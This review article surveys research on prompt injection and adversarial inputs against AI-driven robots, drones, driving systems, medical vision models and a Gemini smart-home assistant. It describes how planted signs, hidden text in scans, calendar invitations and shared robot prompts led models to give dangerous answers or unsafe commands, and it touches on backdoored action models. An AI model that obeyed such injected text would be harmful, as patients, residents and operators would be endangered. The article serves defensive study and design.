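# Prompt injection and adversarial inputs in safety-critical AI agents: filtering, access control and fail-safe design

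## What is prompt injection, and why can a model not tell an order from data?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model. The attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction, although the attacker has no authority to instruct it. The text may come from a chat window, an email, a web page, or a sheet of paper on a wall in view of a robot's camera.

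A large language model is a program that takes text and predicts what is likely to come next, one small unit (a token) at a time. Developers train these models to follow instructions in ordinary language. Most of their usefulness comes from this ability, which attackers also exploit. When models only produced text on a screen, the harm from hijacking one was mostly limited to information. As *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes, engineers now put the same models into robots, driving systems, healthcare software and industrial controls. A hijacked output in these systems can cause physical harm.

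### The agent loop

An agent is a model that repeatedly acts through tools or machinery and observes the results. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot of this kind into a planner, a translator, the hardware and a feedback path. If someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, the planner, a language model, uses a description of the surroundings to break the command into steps. The translator turns each step into something the machine can run, such as a short script or a call to one of its software functions, and motors and grippers carry it out. Sensors then detect what has changed, and the planner uses this information to check whether the step worked and to revise the remaining steps.

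Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write the same loop as a chain. In slightly simplified notation it runs

(u, m, o) → s → h → p → a → r → x

where u is the user's task, m is memory and retrieved documents, o is the raw observation, s is the agent's picture of the world, h is its internal reasoning, p is the plan, a is an executable action, r is the state of the robot afterwards and x is the state of the physical surroundings. The next observation comes from x, and the chain starts again.

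Only u comes from the user. Both m and o can contain text that strangers wrote, and every turn of the loop brings in more of it. Memory makes this worse because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the agent may retrieve planted text much later as if it were its own experience.

Robots interpret images with two related kinds of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, such as a plan. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into movements, so people may be unable to inspect the steps in between.

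### A robot, a package and a notice

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives a mundane example. A hospital operator asks a delivery robot to carry a package of medicine from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The operator's permission covers the public corridor, that package and the obstacle sensors, but not private offices, video recording, or any other package or station. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that deliveries go to Station 103. The language model treats the notice as an update to its task and plans a route to Station 103.

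The new route involves no collision, speeding or rough handling, so a monitor that looks only for physical danger would approve every step, even though the package goes to the wrong place. This can happen without an attacker. The notice might be malicious, genuine or left over from last week, and the robot cannot tell which by reading it more carefully. If the station really has closed, the robot should stop and ask the operator, or wait for a new order from someone entitled to give one.

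Chepuri and Srivastava draw three separate questions from this: whether the movement is physically safe, whether an authorised person permitted it, and whether the robot can still do useful work, which they call liveness. A robot that stops moving whenever it sees a notice does well on the first two but badly on the third. For the second question, they propose a check outside the model that compares each action with the operator's signed order.

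A deployment is safety-critical when its failure can injure people or do irreversible damage. Ma and colleagues give city traffic, factory floors, hospitals and homes as example settings. People cannot undo a collision or a missed dose as they can delete a chatbot's bad answer. Danger is also harder to recognise in advance in physical settings, because it depends on the surroundings as well as the command. Huang and colleagues give the example of the command "move forward", which is harmless in an open room but catastrophic at the edge of a cliff. Ma and colleagues add that small errors grow as they pass round the loop, and that individually safe steps can combine into an unsafe course of action. The hospital robot is a mild example of this last problem, because a patient at Station 101 may go without a drug even though each of the robot's movements is safe.

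Liu and colleagues use "security" for protection against deliberate adversaries, while "safety" also covers failures caused by honest error. A robot may hit a person because it missed them in bad light or because an attacker tricked it into missing them. The difference matters to the engineer because an attacker can study the defence and try again.

### Injections, jailbreaks and adversarial examples

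The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, just after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would abandon a translation task when the passage to be translated contained a competing instruction. Willison (2022) coined the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and argued that the behaviour was a security hole. Developers were building products by appending user input to a fixed instruction, so any user could add instructions that competed with the developer's. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to publish its hidden instructions and, in one exchange, a threat of political violence.

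Both cases are direct injection, which comes through the user's own channel. Indirect injection arrives in material that the model reads while working. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the idea and made the first systematic study of it. According to the paper, people had until then assumed that the attacker was the user. In indirect injection, the attacker instead plants text where someone else's model is likely to find it. One demonstration used Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text on the page that the user could not see changed the chatbot's behaviour. The user is the victim of such an attack and may never learn that it happened.

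Some attacks are hard to classify as direct or indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues mention a website that inserts an instruction into a snippet, which a visitor copies and pastes, unread, into a chatbot. The channel makes this direct injection, because the user enters the text, but the user wrote none of the hostile text and is harmed by it. Such cases suggest that authorship matters more than the channel, even though the channel is usually all that software can check.

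Physical injection is indirect injection through words placed in the surroundings, which a machine reads through a camera or hears through a microphone. The hospital notice would be an example if somebody had put it up to mislead the robot. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs to redirect models that land drones, drive cars and track objects from the air, as well as a real robotic vehicle. The study assumes an attacker who never touches the machine or its network, but who knows the machine's task and its model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and can query the model beforehand. Simply writing an order on a sign did not always work.

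People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Soon after ChatGPT's release, for example, many users found that they could get forbidden answers by placing the request in a fictional scenario. The person typing a jailbreak is usually allowed to use the system, and the problem is the content of the request. In the hospital example, the request is wrong only because of who made it. Delivering a package to Station 103 is an ordinary task for a robot, so no list of forbidden topics would include it.

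With robots a jailbreak also has to clear a practical hurdle. Huang and colleagues report that many tricks which work on chatbots fail here, because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that the robot doesn't have. An injected change of destination has no such trouble, since it asks the robot for something it already does all day. (The two can also combine: a web page can carry a jailbreak to a model whose user wanted nothing of the sort.)

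An adversarial example is an input altered, often in ways a person would not notice, so that a model misreads it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet put the picture in a different class. Unlike a prompt injection, the altered photograph contained no instruction.

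### One sequence of tokens

The software around a language model combines the developer's standing rules (the system prompt), the user's request, the earlier conversation and any fetched web page or document into a single sequence of tokens. It inserts special tokens called role markers between the parts to show whether the text that follows comes from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. By convention, the model should prioritize system instructions over the user's and treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

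*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the markers back to early models, which simply continued a text. Someone who typed a sum might get back another sum instead of an answer, so users laid out the prompt like a script, with a name before each speaker's lines. Developers later replaced the names with formal markers that the software adds and users do not control. They kept finding new uses for the markers, including establishing trust, and the paper says systems now depend on what began as a formatting trick.

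An operating system also ranks its programs, but it enforces the ranking through the processor, which blocks any operation for which a program lacks the privilege. A language model has no such mechanism. A role marker is one more token in the input, and training determines how much it influences the output.

A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, by looking it up in a table. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a standard model has one embedding per token. The word "deliver" therefore becomes the same numbers whether the operator typed it or a stranger put it on a web page. Because the embedding doesn't encode the token's role, the model has to infer that role from context, which it must have learned to do during training.

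A vision-language model processes images together with its text instructions. Burbano and colleagues write its output as y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)), where f_v and f_t convert the image I and the text prompt p into one shared space of numbers, and f_l is a language model that processes the two together. The operator's order and the words on the notice reach the hospital robot through different hardware, but both become inputs to the same calculation.

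So the model has to infer who is speaking. To measure how well it does this, Ye and colleagues wrapped the same neutral passages of web text in each of five role markers in turn (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply to the user, and tool output). They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a given token. Since the passages were identical across the five roles, the probe could learn only the marker's effect on the activations.

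They next applied the probe to a sample of 200 real conversations. They put the users' messages inside the marker for tool output, as if an agent had fetched them. Across four models, the probe gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88% and "tool" no more than 20%, whereas "tool" would have been close to 100% if the marker determined how the models classified text. The models internally represented text that sounded like a user as user text, whatever its label. In a related test on system prompts, a passage registered less as system text the further it was from the start of the input, and inserting extra system markers made no difference.

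How strongly a command registers as user text also correlates with whether the agent obeys it. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file while it summarised a web page, keeping the hostile command fixed and varying only the framing around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the band where the command registered least as user text, and in 70% in the band where it registered most.

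This is good evidence that misidentifying the source of text is a large part of the problem, but it has limits. The four models are mid-sized, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and anyone can download their weights. The probe needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on the largest commercial systems, which may separate the roles more clearly. The probe also assumes that roles correspond to directions in the model's internal space. The link to success rates supports that assumption but does not prove it.

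Ye and colleagues also distinguish two reasons a model might resist an injection. It might identify the text as coming from a web page, in which case the phrasing shouldn't matter. Or it might resist because the text resembles attacks from its training, in which case a new attack may get through. The model's behavior looks the same in both cases until someone tries a new kind of attack. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly rely on resemblance to attacks from training.

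### Why the SQL comparison misleads

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases, and a careless website builds these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If the visitor types SQL where a name should go, the database runs that data as code, and the visitor may be able to copy or delete everything.

The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever arrives in that slot as a value, so no choice of characters can turn it into a command, even in an attack nobody has foreseen.

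Willison saw the similarity to SQL injection at once and hoped for the same fix, which would give a model one input for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already offered a version of GPT-3 with separate fields for the two, but text in the data field could still take over the model. A few days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted to knowing how to prevent SQL injection and many other exploits but having no idea how to prevent this one reliably. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the first post saying that separating the inputs looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

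*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. Databases and processors handle instructions and data differently, so an engineer can enforce the separation. Some ARM processors, for example, tag regions of memory according to their purpose. A language model only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, training the model to favour its real instructions and marking which text is data are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it.

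David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a less privileged party tricks a program with high privileges into using them on its behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The sensible course is therefore to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what they can do. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

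The claim that a model makes no distinction at all between orders and data is too strong as a description of how trained models behave. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested ignored a plain injected command nearly every time. Using the same embedding for a token whether it belongs to an instruction or to data is also a design choice. Zverev and colleagues instead rotate the embeddings of data tokens, so that the role is present from the first layer on, and this makes injections succeed less often but does not stop them. David C writes only that injection "may" never have a complete fix.

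Despite these objections, a parameterised query still guarantees that data won't be run as a command, whatever the attacker writes. A trained model only tends to keep the two apart. Its success rate was measured on a particular set of attacks, and an attacker can write one outside that set. This hardly matters for a chatbot that recommends restaurants, but it is the main problem for a machine that carries medicine.

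### Seeing wrongly and obeying wrongly

Adversarial examples have a separate cause, which is simplest to show in a linear classifier. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input x_i (such as the brightness of a pixel) by a weight w_i and adds the results to get a total, w·x. It outputs "stop sign" if the total is positive and "something else" if it is negative.

An attacker who can change every input by at most a small amount e raises the score most by increasing each input with a positive weight by e and decreasing each input with a negative weight by e. Each input then adds e times |w_i| to the score, so the total shift is e times the sum of |w_i|. With 10,000 inputs, an average |w_i| of 0.01 and an e of 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0. If the classifier converts its score into a probability with the standard logistic function, that shift is enough to take it from 62% confidence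 in one answer to 62% confidence in the other.

Random changes of the same size would do almost nothing, because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, the typical shift from random changes is about 0.01, a hundredth as much, so ordinary camera noise rarely causes such errors even though a deliberate pattern can. The shift from a deliberate pattern also grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, and at the same average weight the shift would be about 15.

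With this account, Goodfellow and colleagues challenged the view, common at the time, that the problem came from deep networks being highly non-linear. A linear model can have the same problem. The researchers trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved each pixel by up to a quarter of its range in the direction that made errors more likely, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered that much.

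This explanation is less certain for deep networks because it assumes that they behave almost linearly near a given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false. A normal image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the path towards the adversarial version bent more than a path in a random direction. The arithmetic still shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully explain why a modern vision system fails.

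A legible sign works differently, as an experiment with a robot arm's planner shows. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked vision-language models to plan the next move. Each photograph also showed a printed note, which either gave a harmless greeting or contradicted or replaced the operator's command. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, all well behind the current ones, so the success rates matter less here than the explanations the models gave with their plans. In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the explanation referred to the note, which the model had read correctly and deferred to.

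That figure needs some caution because Samarakoon and colleagues sorted the explanations by keyword, and the answer format put each explanation after the decision, so it could be a justification made up afterwards. But the harmless greeting never produced the attacker's result, so it is hard to doubt that the content of the notes caused that result. In most of the failed attacks, the explanation did not mention the note at all. Explicit rejections made up 29.6% of the failures for Gemini, 20.2% for Qwen and 11.2% for GPT-4o. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore have been inattention, and a more attentive model could lose that resistance.

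The two problems therefore call for different defenses. Better perception helps against an altered image, but it may make a robot more vulnerable to a sign, because the robot can only follow instructions it can read. The two problems overlap somewhat, since Burbano and colleagues found that a sign's appearance affected the outcome as well as its wording. But Liu and colleagues are surely right about the typical case, in which the sensor works perfectly and the system wrongly treats a description of the world as a command.

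The hospital robot also cannot protect itself by ignoring writing, because it may need the number on the door to find Station 101 and should take some account of a notice about a wet floor. A filter for malicious language would not catch the notice about Station 103, which is polite, plausible and possibly true. The robot lacks a rule about what a notice is allowed to change. Such a rule might let a notice change the route down the corridor, but never the destination.

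## What has been shown against robots, vehicles, hospitals and industrial plants?

Besides showing a robot a printed notice, an attacker could tamper with its model before installation, plant text in its memory, shine a light into its camera or send it false messages from another robot. Liu and colleagues surveyed research up to 15 August 2026 on robots, drones and vehicles that run on such models. They collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, and sorted them by where the attacker gets in.

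### Twelve ways in

To find that point, Liu and colleagues look for the first trust boundary the attacker crosses, which is the earliest place where the attacker can directly corrupt information the system relies on. They call this place the attack surface. The notice about Station 103 enters through the "physical semantic environment", because the camera reads it correctly but the model wrongly treats it as authoritative. A patterned sticker that makes the robot misread a door number enters through perception. Both attacks leave a robot at the wrong door, so sorting them by outcome would hide this difference.

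The survey has twelve surfaces in five layers:

| Layer | Attack surface | Attack records (of 58) | Defence records (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Models, training data and components | 16 | 12 |
| Information input | User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Information input | Context, memory and retrieval | 2 | 2 |
| Information input | Physical semantic environment (signs, screens, labels) | 10 | 5 |
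| Information input | Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Information input | World state and location | 4 | 8 |
| Cognition and decision | Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Cognition and decision | Plans and goals | 17 | 22 |
| Cognition and decision | Action, code and tool interfaces | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
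| Physical execution | Motor control and availability | 5 | 18 |

Many records involve several surfaces, so the columns add up to more than 58 and 61. An action interface is the point where a model's output becomes something a machine can run, such as code, a tool call or a movement command.

Perception and action interfaces each appear in half of the attack records, but 46 of the 61 defences cover action interfaces. Liu and colleagues think engineers who can't fully trust a model prefer to put a barrier just before it moves anything. That is sensible, but a barrier that checks only for dangerous movements would still let the hospital robot drive to Station 103.

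Memory and retrieval appear in only two attack records and two defence records. These counts measure what researchers study, not how often attacks happen, so they don't show that memory and retrieval are safe. Perception and action attract more papers partly because VLAs are popular and quantitative tests are easy to build for them. Memory may matter more in practice, since planted text can resurface in later tasks. Networks and outside services have the fewest defences relative to attacks, with two defence records and six attack records.

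The field is also young, with 30 of the 58 attack records dating from 2026. A large share of the studies ran mainly in simulation.

Liu and colleagues recommend that studies report attack success at two stages. The planning rate is the share of test tasks in which the plan meets the attacker's goal, and the execution rate is the share in which the final state of the physical world meets that goal. Suppose 80 of 100 plans meet the attacker's goal, but in 60 of those cases the robot arm can't reach the object or a collision check stops it. The planning rate is 80% and the execution rate is 20%. Most of the experiments below measured a model's plan or answer, so they provide less evidence about execution.

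Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has, and Huang and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's weights and the robot's full software interface. A gray-box attacker knows roughly how the system works, such as which model does the planning, but can't reach the motor controllers or hardware safety filters. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and can only give the system inputs. White-box attacks are the most powerful but the least practical, since they usually require an insider or a complete leak.

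### Misleading signs for drones and cars

Burbano and colleagues tested their misleading signs, an attack they call CHAI, on three tasks. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose between a crowded rooftop and an empty one. In the second, a research driving system called DriveLM used photographs from a car's front camera to choose an action, such as braking or turning. In the third, CloudTrack, a system that follows objects from a drone, had to decide whether a car belonged to the Santa Cruz police. They ran each task with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights.

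An attack counted as a success if the model gave the answer that the attacker wanted. The most useful results come from images that played no part in designing the signs, because a real attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see. The table gives the share of those images on which each model gave the attacker's answer:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
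|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

In the columns without a sign, InternVL still chose the attacker's driving action a third of the time, so the sign accounts for only about 18 of the 51 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made these mistakes without a sign, and the signs affected it far more. Burbano and colleagues attribute the larger effect to GPT-4o's better reading of text.

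The whole study used a little over a hundred images, and its headline numbers vary both within the paper and between sources. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for tracking, while its tables show about 92%. For drone landing, the paper reports 72.8% on the images used to design the signs, while UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives 68.1%.

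Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in AirSim, a drone simulator, because still images don't show how a drone's view changes as it descends. The scene had one clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign on it, despite changes in height, angle and light. They don't report the number of runs, and the test replayed one flight path over one pair of roofs.

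The hardware test used a small robotic car in a university corridor, with a second vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o produced a command to go ahead in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the blocking vehicle and 93% with a sign beside it. The figures for InternVL were 17%, 54% and 42%. These rates come from photographs taken through the car's camera in varied light and positions, so they are best read as rates of wrong commands, not collisions. The trials without a sign also left out the objects that carried the signs. A blank sign in the same place would have been a better control because it would have separated the effect of the words from that of the extra object.

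Still, GPT-4o's explanations make poor perception an unlikely cause of its errors. In one case, the model noted the vehicle ahead and the danger of a collision, but then concluded from the sign that it was safe to move forward. Similarly, DriveLM still identified the pedestrians in the road when a sign caused it to turn towards them.

Burbano and colleagues call their attacker black-box, but its knowledge of the system prompt puts it closer to what Huang and colleagues call gray-box.

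These experiments don't show that a sign can steer a commercial self-driving car. In them, a general-purpose model was given a picture, and its answer was used as the decision. A commercial car may use a language model only to describe unusual scenes, or not at all, and may brake for an obstacle regardless of what is written on a sign. There is somewhat more reason for concern about drones, because several commercial flight controllers let people run off-the-shelf models, as Burbano and colleagues point out.

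### Models that produce movements directly

Unlike the systems above, vision-language-action models (VLAs) can produce movements without first stating a decision in words. They account for 25 of the 58 attack records in the survey by Liu and colleagues.

UPA-RFAS, a representative 2025 study in that survey, presents a printed patch that is placed in view of a robot's camera and intended to work against more than one VLA. The study tested the patch in simulation and on a real robot. The patch is an adversarial example, not an injected instruction.

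Such an attack can do more to a robot than to an image classifier, because the robot's mistakes change what it sees next. VLAs often produce movements in short batches. A patch that slightly alters the start of one batch changes where the arm ends up, which changes the camera's view and then the next batch. Liu and colleagues argue that the size of the change to the image is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and that studies should measure how far the robot's path drifts and whether it collides with anything.

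There is less evidence from hardware than from simulation. On a real robot, a printed patch has to keep working as the robot moves, the lighting changes, objects block the view and the camera adjusts its exposure. The survey lists other VLA studies that used real robots, including BadVLA and Phantom Menace, but DropVLA and SilentDrift ran only in simulation. The studies also assume different attackers. BadVLA, DropVLA and SilentDrift use backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with training so that the model misbehaves when a trigger appears. That requires access to the supply chain, whereas anyone who can enter the room can put up a patch. A company that trains its own model and controls access to its building would not face either attack in the form tested.

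### One hijacked robot in a team

A hospital or warehouse may run several robots under one planner, so a hostile notice that only one of them reads could affect the rest. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested this in a simulated kitchen. The system they used, LLaMAR, normally sends every robot's observations to a language model in a single call, and the model returns one action for each robot. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and fairly old.

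The attacker in this study can see the room and knows the robots' names but nothing about the prompts. The researchers added hostile text directly to a robot's observations, as if its camera had read a notice, so the results exclude reading errors and are an upper bound. The system also had no filters or safety checks. The study included 252 runs, but most conditions had only five each.

The robots' job was to put food in a fridge, while the attacker usually wanted them to break a mug and an egg. In runs with a single robot, it ignored the attack and finished its job in only 6 of 80. Even without an attack, it finished in only seven runs out of ten, so injection did not cause some of the failures. Longer sabotage was harder to bring about. When the attacker's text came through the observations, the robot completed an average of 63% of the steps toward the attacker's two-step goal, but only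 15% for a four-step goal that involved putting a knife in a microwave.

In a two-robot team, hostile text placed only in the observations of Alice, the robot listed first in the prompt, also affected the other robot, Bob. Bob took hostile actions in all five runs, averaging 2.0 to Alice's 0.6. When only Bob's observations contained the text, Alice took no hostile actions in any of the five runs. In a team of three, the attack spread from the first robot to each of the others in three of five runs, but it did not spread from the last robot.

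Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt, saying that the model has already chosen Alice's action when it reaches Bob's hostile text. That can't be quite right, because the model receives both robots' observations before it writes either action. Their data suggest instead that the model tends to give extra jobs to robots further down the list. When both robots received the text, Bob again took most of the hostile actions, 7.2 to Alice's 2.4. Either way, accident investigators can't assume that the robot that smashed the egg was the one that read the notice.

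The obvious remedy is to give each robot its own call to the model, containing only its own observations. In a direct comparison, Bob joined in the attack in three of five runs with the shared call and in none of five with separate calls. This is weak evidence on its own, because if three of the ten runs were going to spread the attack anyway, all three would land in the shared group by chance one time in twelve. But the attack also spread in all five runs of an earlier batch that used the same shared setup. Pooling the two batches gives eight of ten against none of five, a split that extreme would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With a team of three, separate calls also kept both other robots from joining the attack in all five runs.

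Separate calls did not protect Alice, the robot that read the attacker's text. Alice still completed half of the attacker's goal on average, and its hostile actions rose from 0.8 to 4.4 per run because it could no longer hand the work to Bob. When both robots received the text, Bob followed it in every run.

The separation also had gaps because the robots still shared a planner and a memory. The planner put the attacker's subtasks on Bob's list in three of five runs, although Bob ignored them and worked on the main task. A variant of the attack, written to get around the separation, put hostile content into the shared memory in all five runs, and that content appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four. In one run Bob acted on it, after the team had finished its assigned job.

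It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a real fleet. Many fleets may give each robot its own model and let the robots exchange messages, which would remove the shared prompt but create new channels for attack. The simulator also allows unrealistic actions, such as slicing an egg that has already been smashed.

### Scans, surgery and medical advice

Medical studies have tested whether injected text can change a model's output about a patient. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included CT and MRI scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. The prompt, the image itself or the image before it contained hidden instructions to overlook the cancer, some in text too faint or small for a person to notice easily.

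GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without an attack and 89% with one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%. The attack success rate ranged from 33% to 67% across the four models, after subtracting the cancers they missed without an attack. The study's 594 attacks all reused the same 18 cases, so they are better evidence of whether the attack works than of how often it would work across a hospital's patients.

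An attacker would have to alter the image before it reached the model. Clusmann and colleagues suggest this is plausible because hospitals routinely receive scans from outside clinics, sometimes on an unprotected disc.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) showed four models 100 recorded clips of surgery and asked questions such as whether there was bleeding or whether a surgical sponge was in view. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the four, answered 80% correctly without an attack and 50% when misleading text stayed on screen for the whole clip. Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 16%. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered at least 71% correctly.

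False text caused both missed bleeds and false alarms. On ten clips with visible bleeding, it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. On ten clips without bleeding, text claiming there was bleeding cut Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. A surgeon who sees a false warning can look again, but a missed bleed may be worse if the team has come to rely on the alert. Even without an attack, several of the models were right less than half the time on some questions about surgical skill and safe technique, so they weren't ready for that work.

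Chatbots that give medical advice were easier to mislead. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated patients with 12 problems and used software to add hidden instructions to the patients' messages. Three lightweight models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 dialogues, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. In 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues, the unsafe advice was still there two turns later.

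The researchers then tried the most dangerous case, thalidomide for a pregnant patient, on three stronger models. Under attack, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None of the models recommended it without the attack. Five runs per model are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that the problem was not confined to cheap models in October 2025.

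Not all these results show new dangers. In the test of the stronger models, Lee and colleagues assume malicious code in the patient's browser that changes messages before they reach the model. That code could also change the reply on the patient's screen, however well the model resists injection. In the surgery study, Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter the video between the camera and the model. That attacker could also blur out the bleeding. Adding text may be easier than making a convincing fake image, so injection still has some use, but it gives this attacker less than a notice on a wall gives a passer-by with no access to the system.

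The three studies show that the models' answers can become dangerous, but none tested a product in use at a hospital, with a doctor or pharmacist who could catch mistakes. Whether patients would be harmed depends on who acts on the answers. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people check critical decisions.

### A calendar invitation and a boiler

The household case differs because the researchers attacked a commercial product that already controlled physical devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) targeted assistants based on Google's Gemini, which could read a user's email and calendar and operate smart-home equipment. The attacker sends an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation that contains hidden instructions. When the user later asks about the day's meetings, the assistant reads the instructions and may act on them.

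They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, all on their own accounts. Most involved information, such as leaking emails or deleting appointments, but in others the assistant opened windows and switched on a boiler. OODA Loop's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* places the demonstration in a flat in Tel Aviv, where the lights went out, the boiler came on and the shutters over four windows rolled up. (Shutters are less alarming than windows, though an open shutter could still help a burglar.)

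The attacker needed no access to the model and no special equipment. According to Nassi and colleagues, an invitation or email with a simple prompt in its subject line was enough. However, the victim had to take part unknowingly. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reports that the hidden instruction took effect after the user asked Gemini for a summary of the calendar and then thanked it.

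Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google's reply called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them, but the company treated the fixes as a high priority. Before the findings became public, it had added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. The demonstration is therefore little evidence of whether the same attack would work on Gemini today. It does show that a major company had let a model that reads strangers' messages control equipment in people's homes without enough safeguards.

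The physical stakes were modest. The researchers rate turning on a boiler as a moderate safety impact and opening a window as severe, because a burglar might use it. They reserve "critical" for threats to life, such as someone taking over a moving car. An assistant that could unlock the front door or turn on a gas hob would be more worrying, but whether it can depends on which devices a household connects and what the maker lets the assistant do with them.

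### Industrial plants

The evidence for industrial plants is indirect. None of the experiments above involved an agent that runs a production line, pumping station or chemical process, and the survey by Liu and colleagues covers robots and vehicles but not process control.

The most relevant part of that survey covers the software that carries messages between a robot's components. A forged message used to affect perhaps one controller. If the system now converts messages to text for a language model, the model may treat the forgery as trusted evidence and base a whole plan on it. A plant agent that reads alarms, maintenance logs and work orders could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, much as the home assistant was vulnerable to instructions hidden in calendar entries.

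That would not necessarily move a valve. Some plants may use a model only to advise an operator, and many have separate protection systems that shut down a process at fixed limits, regardless of commands from the control software. An attack that stayed inside those limits could still waste material or stop production. Success rates from a simulated kitchen or a medical chatbot do not measure the risk to a refinery.

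### Has anyone been hurt?

Everything described above was a demonstration by researchers. None of these works documents any injury or equipment damage caused by a prompt injection outside a test.

It may still have happened, because an injected instruction can leave very little trace. The hospital robot's log would show an ordinary trip to Station 103, and an investigator would learn about the notice only if someone had kept the camera images or the text that the model read from them. Investigators may also blame faulty hardware or an ordinary model error before they consider an attack.

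Incident databases can mislead in the other direction, because counting every entry as an accident overstates how much physical damage prompt injection has done. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, records the smart-home demonstration, in which the researchers attacked their own accounts and nobody was harmed.

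Descriptions of criminal attacks on software agents are vague. Nassi and colleagues mention the "minimal occurrences of such attacks in the wild" as one reason why companies underrated the danger, and Engadget called indirect injections "exceedingly rare". Both descriptions date from August 2025 and neither is a count, so they provide little evidence about the situation at the end of 2026. Even a well-documented theft of files through an email assistant would mainly confirm that models follow instructions from strangers, which the experiments already show. To injure someone, an attacker would also need a machine that acts on the model's output without an effective check in between.

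## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

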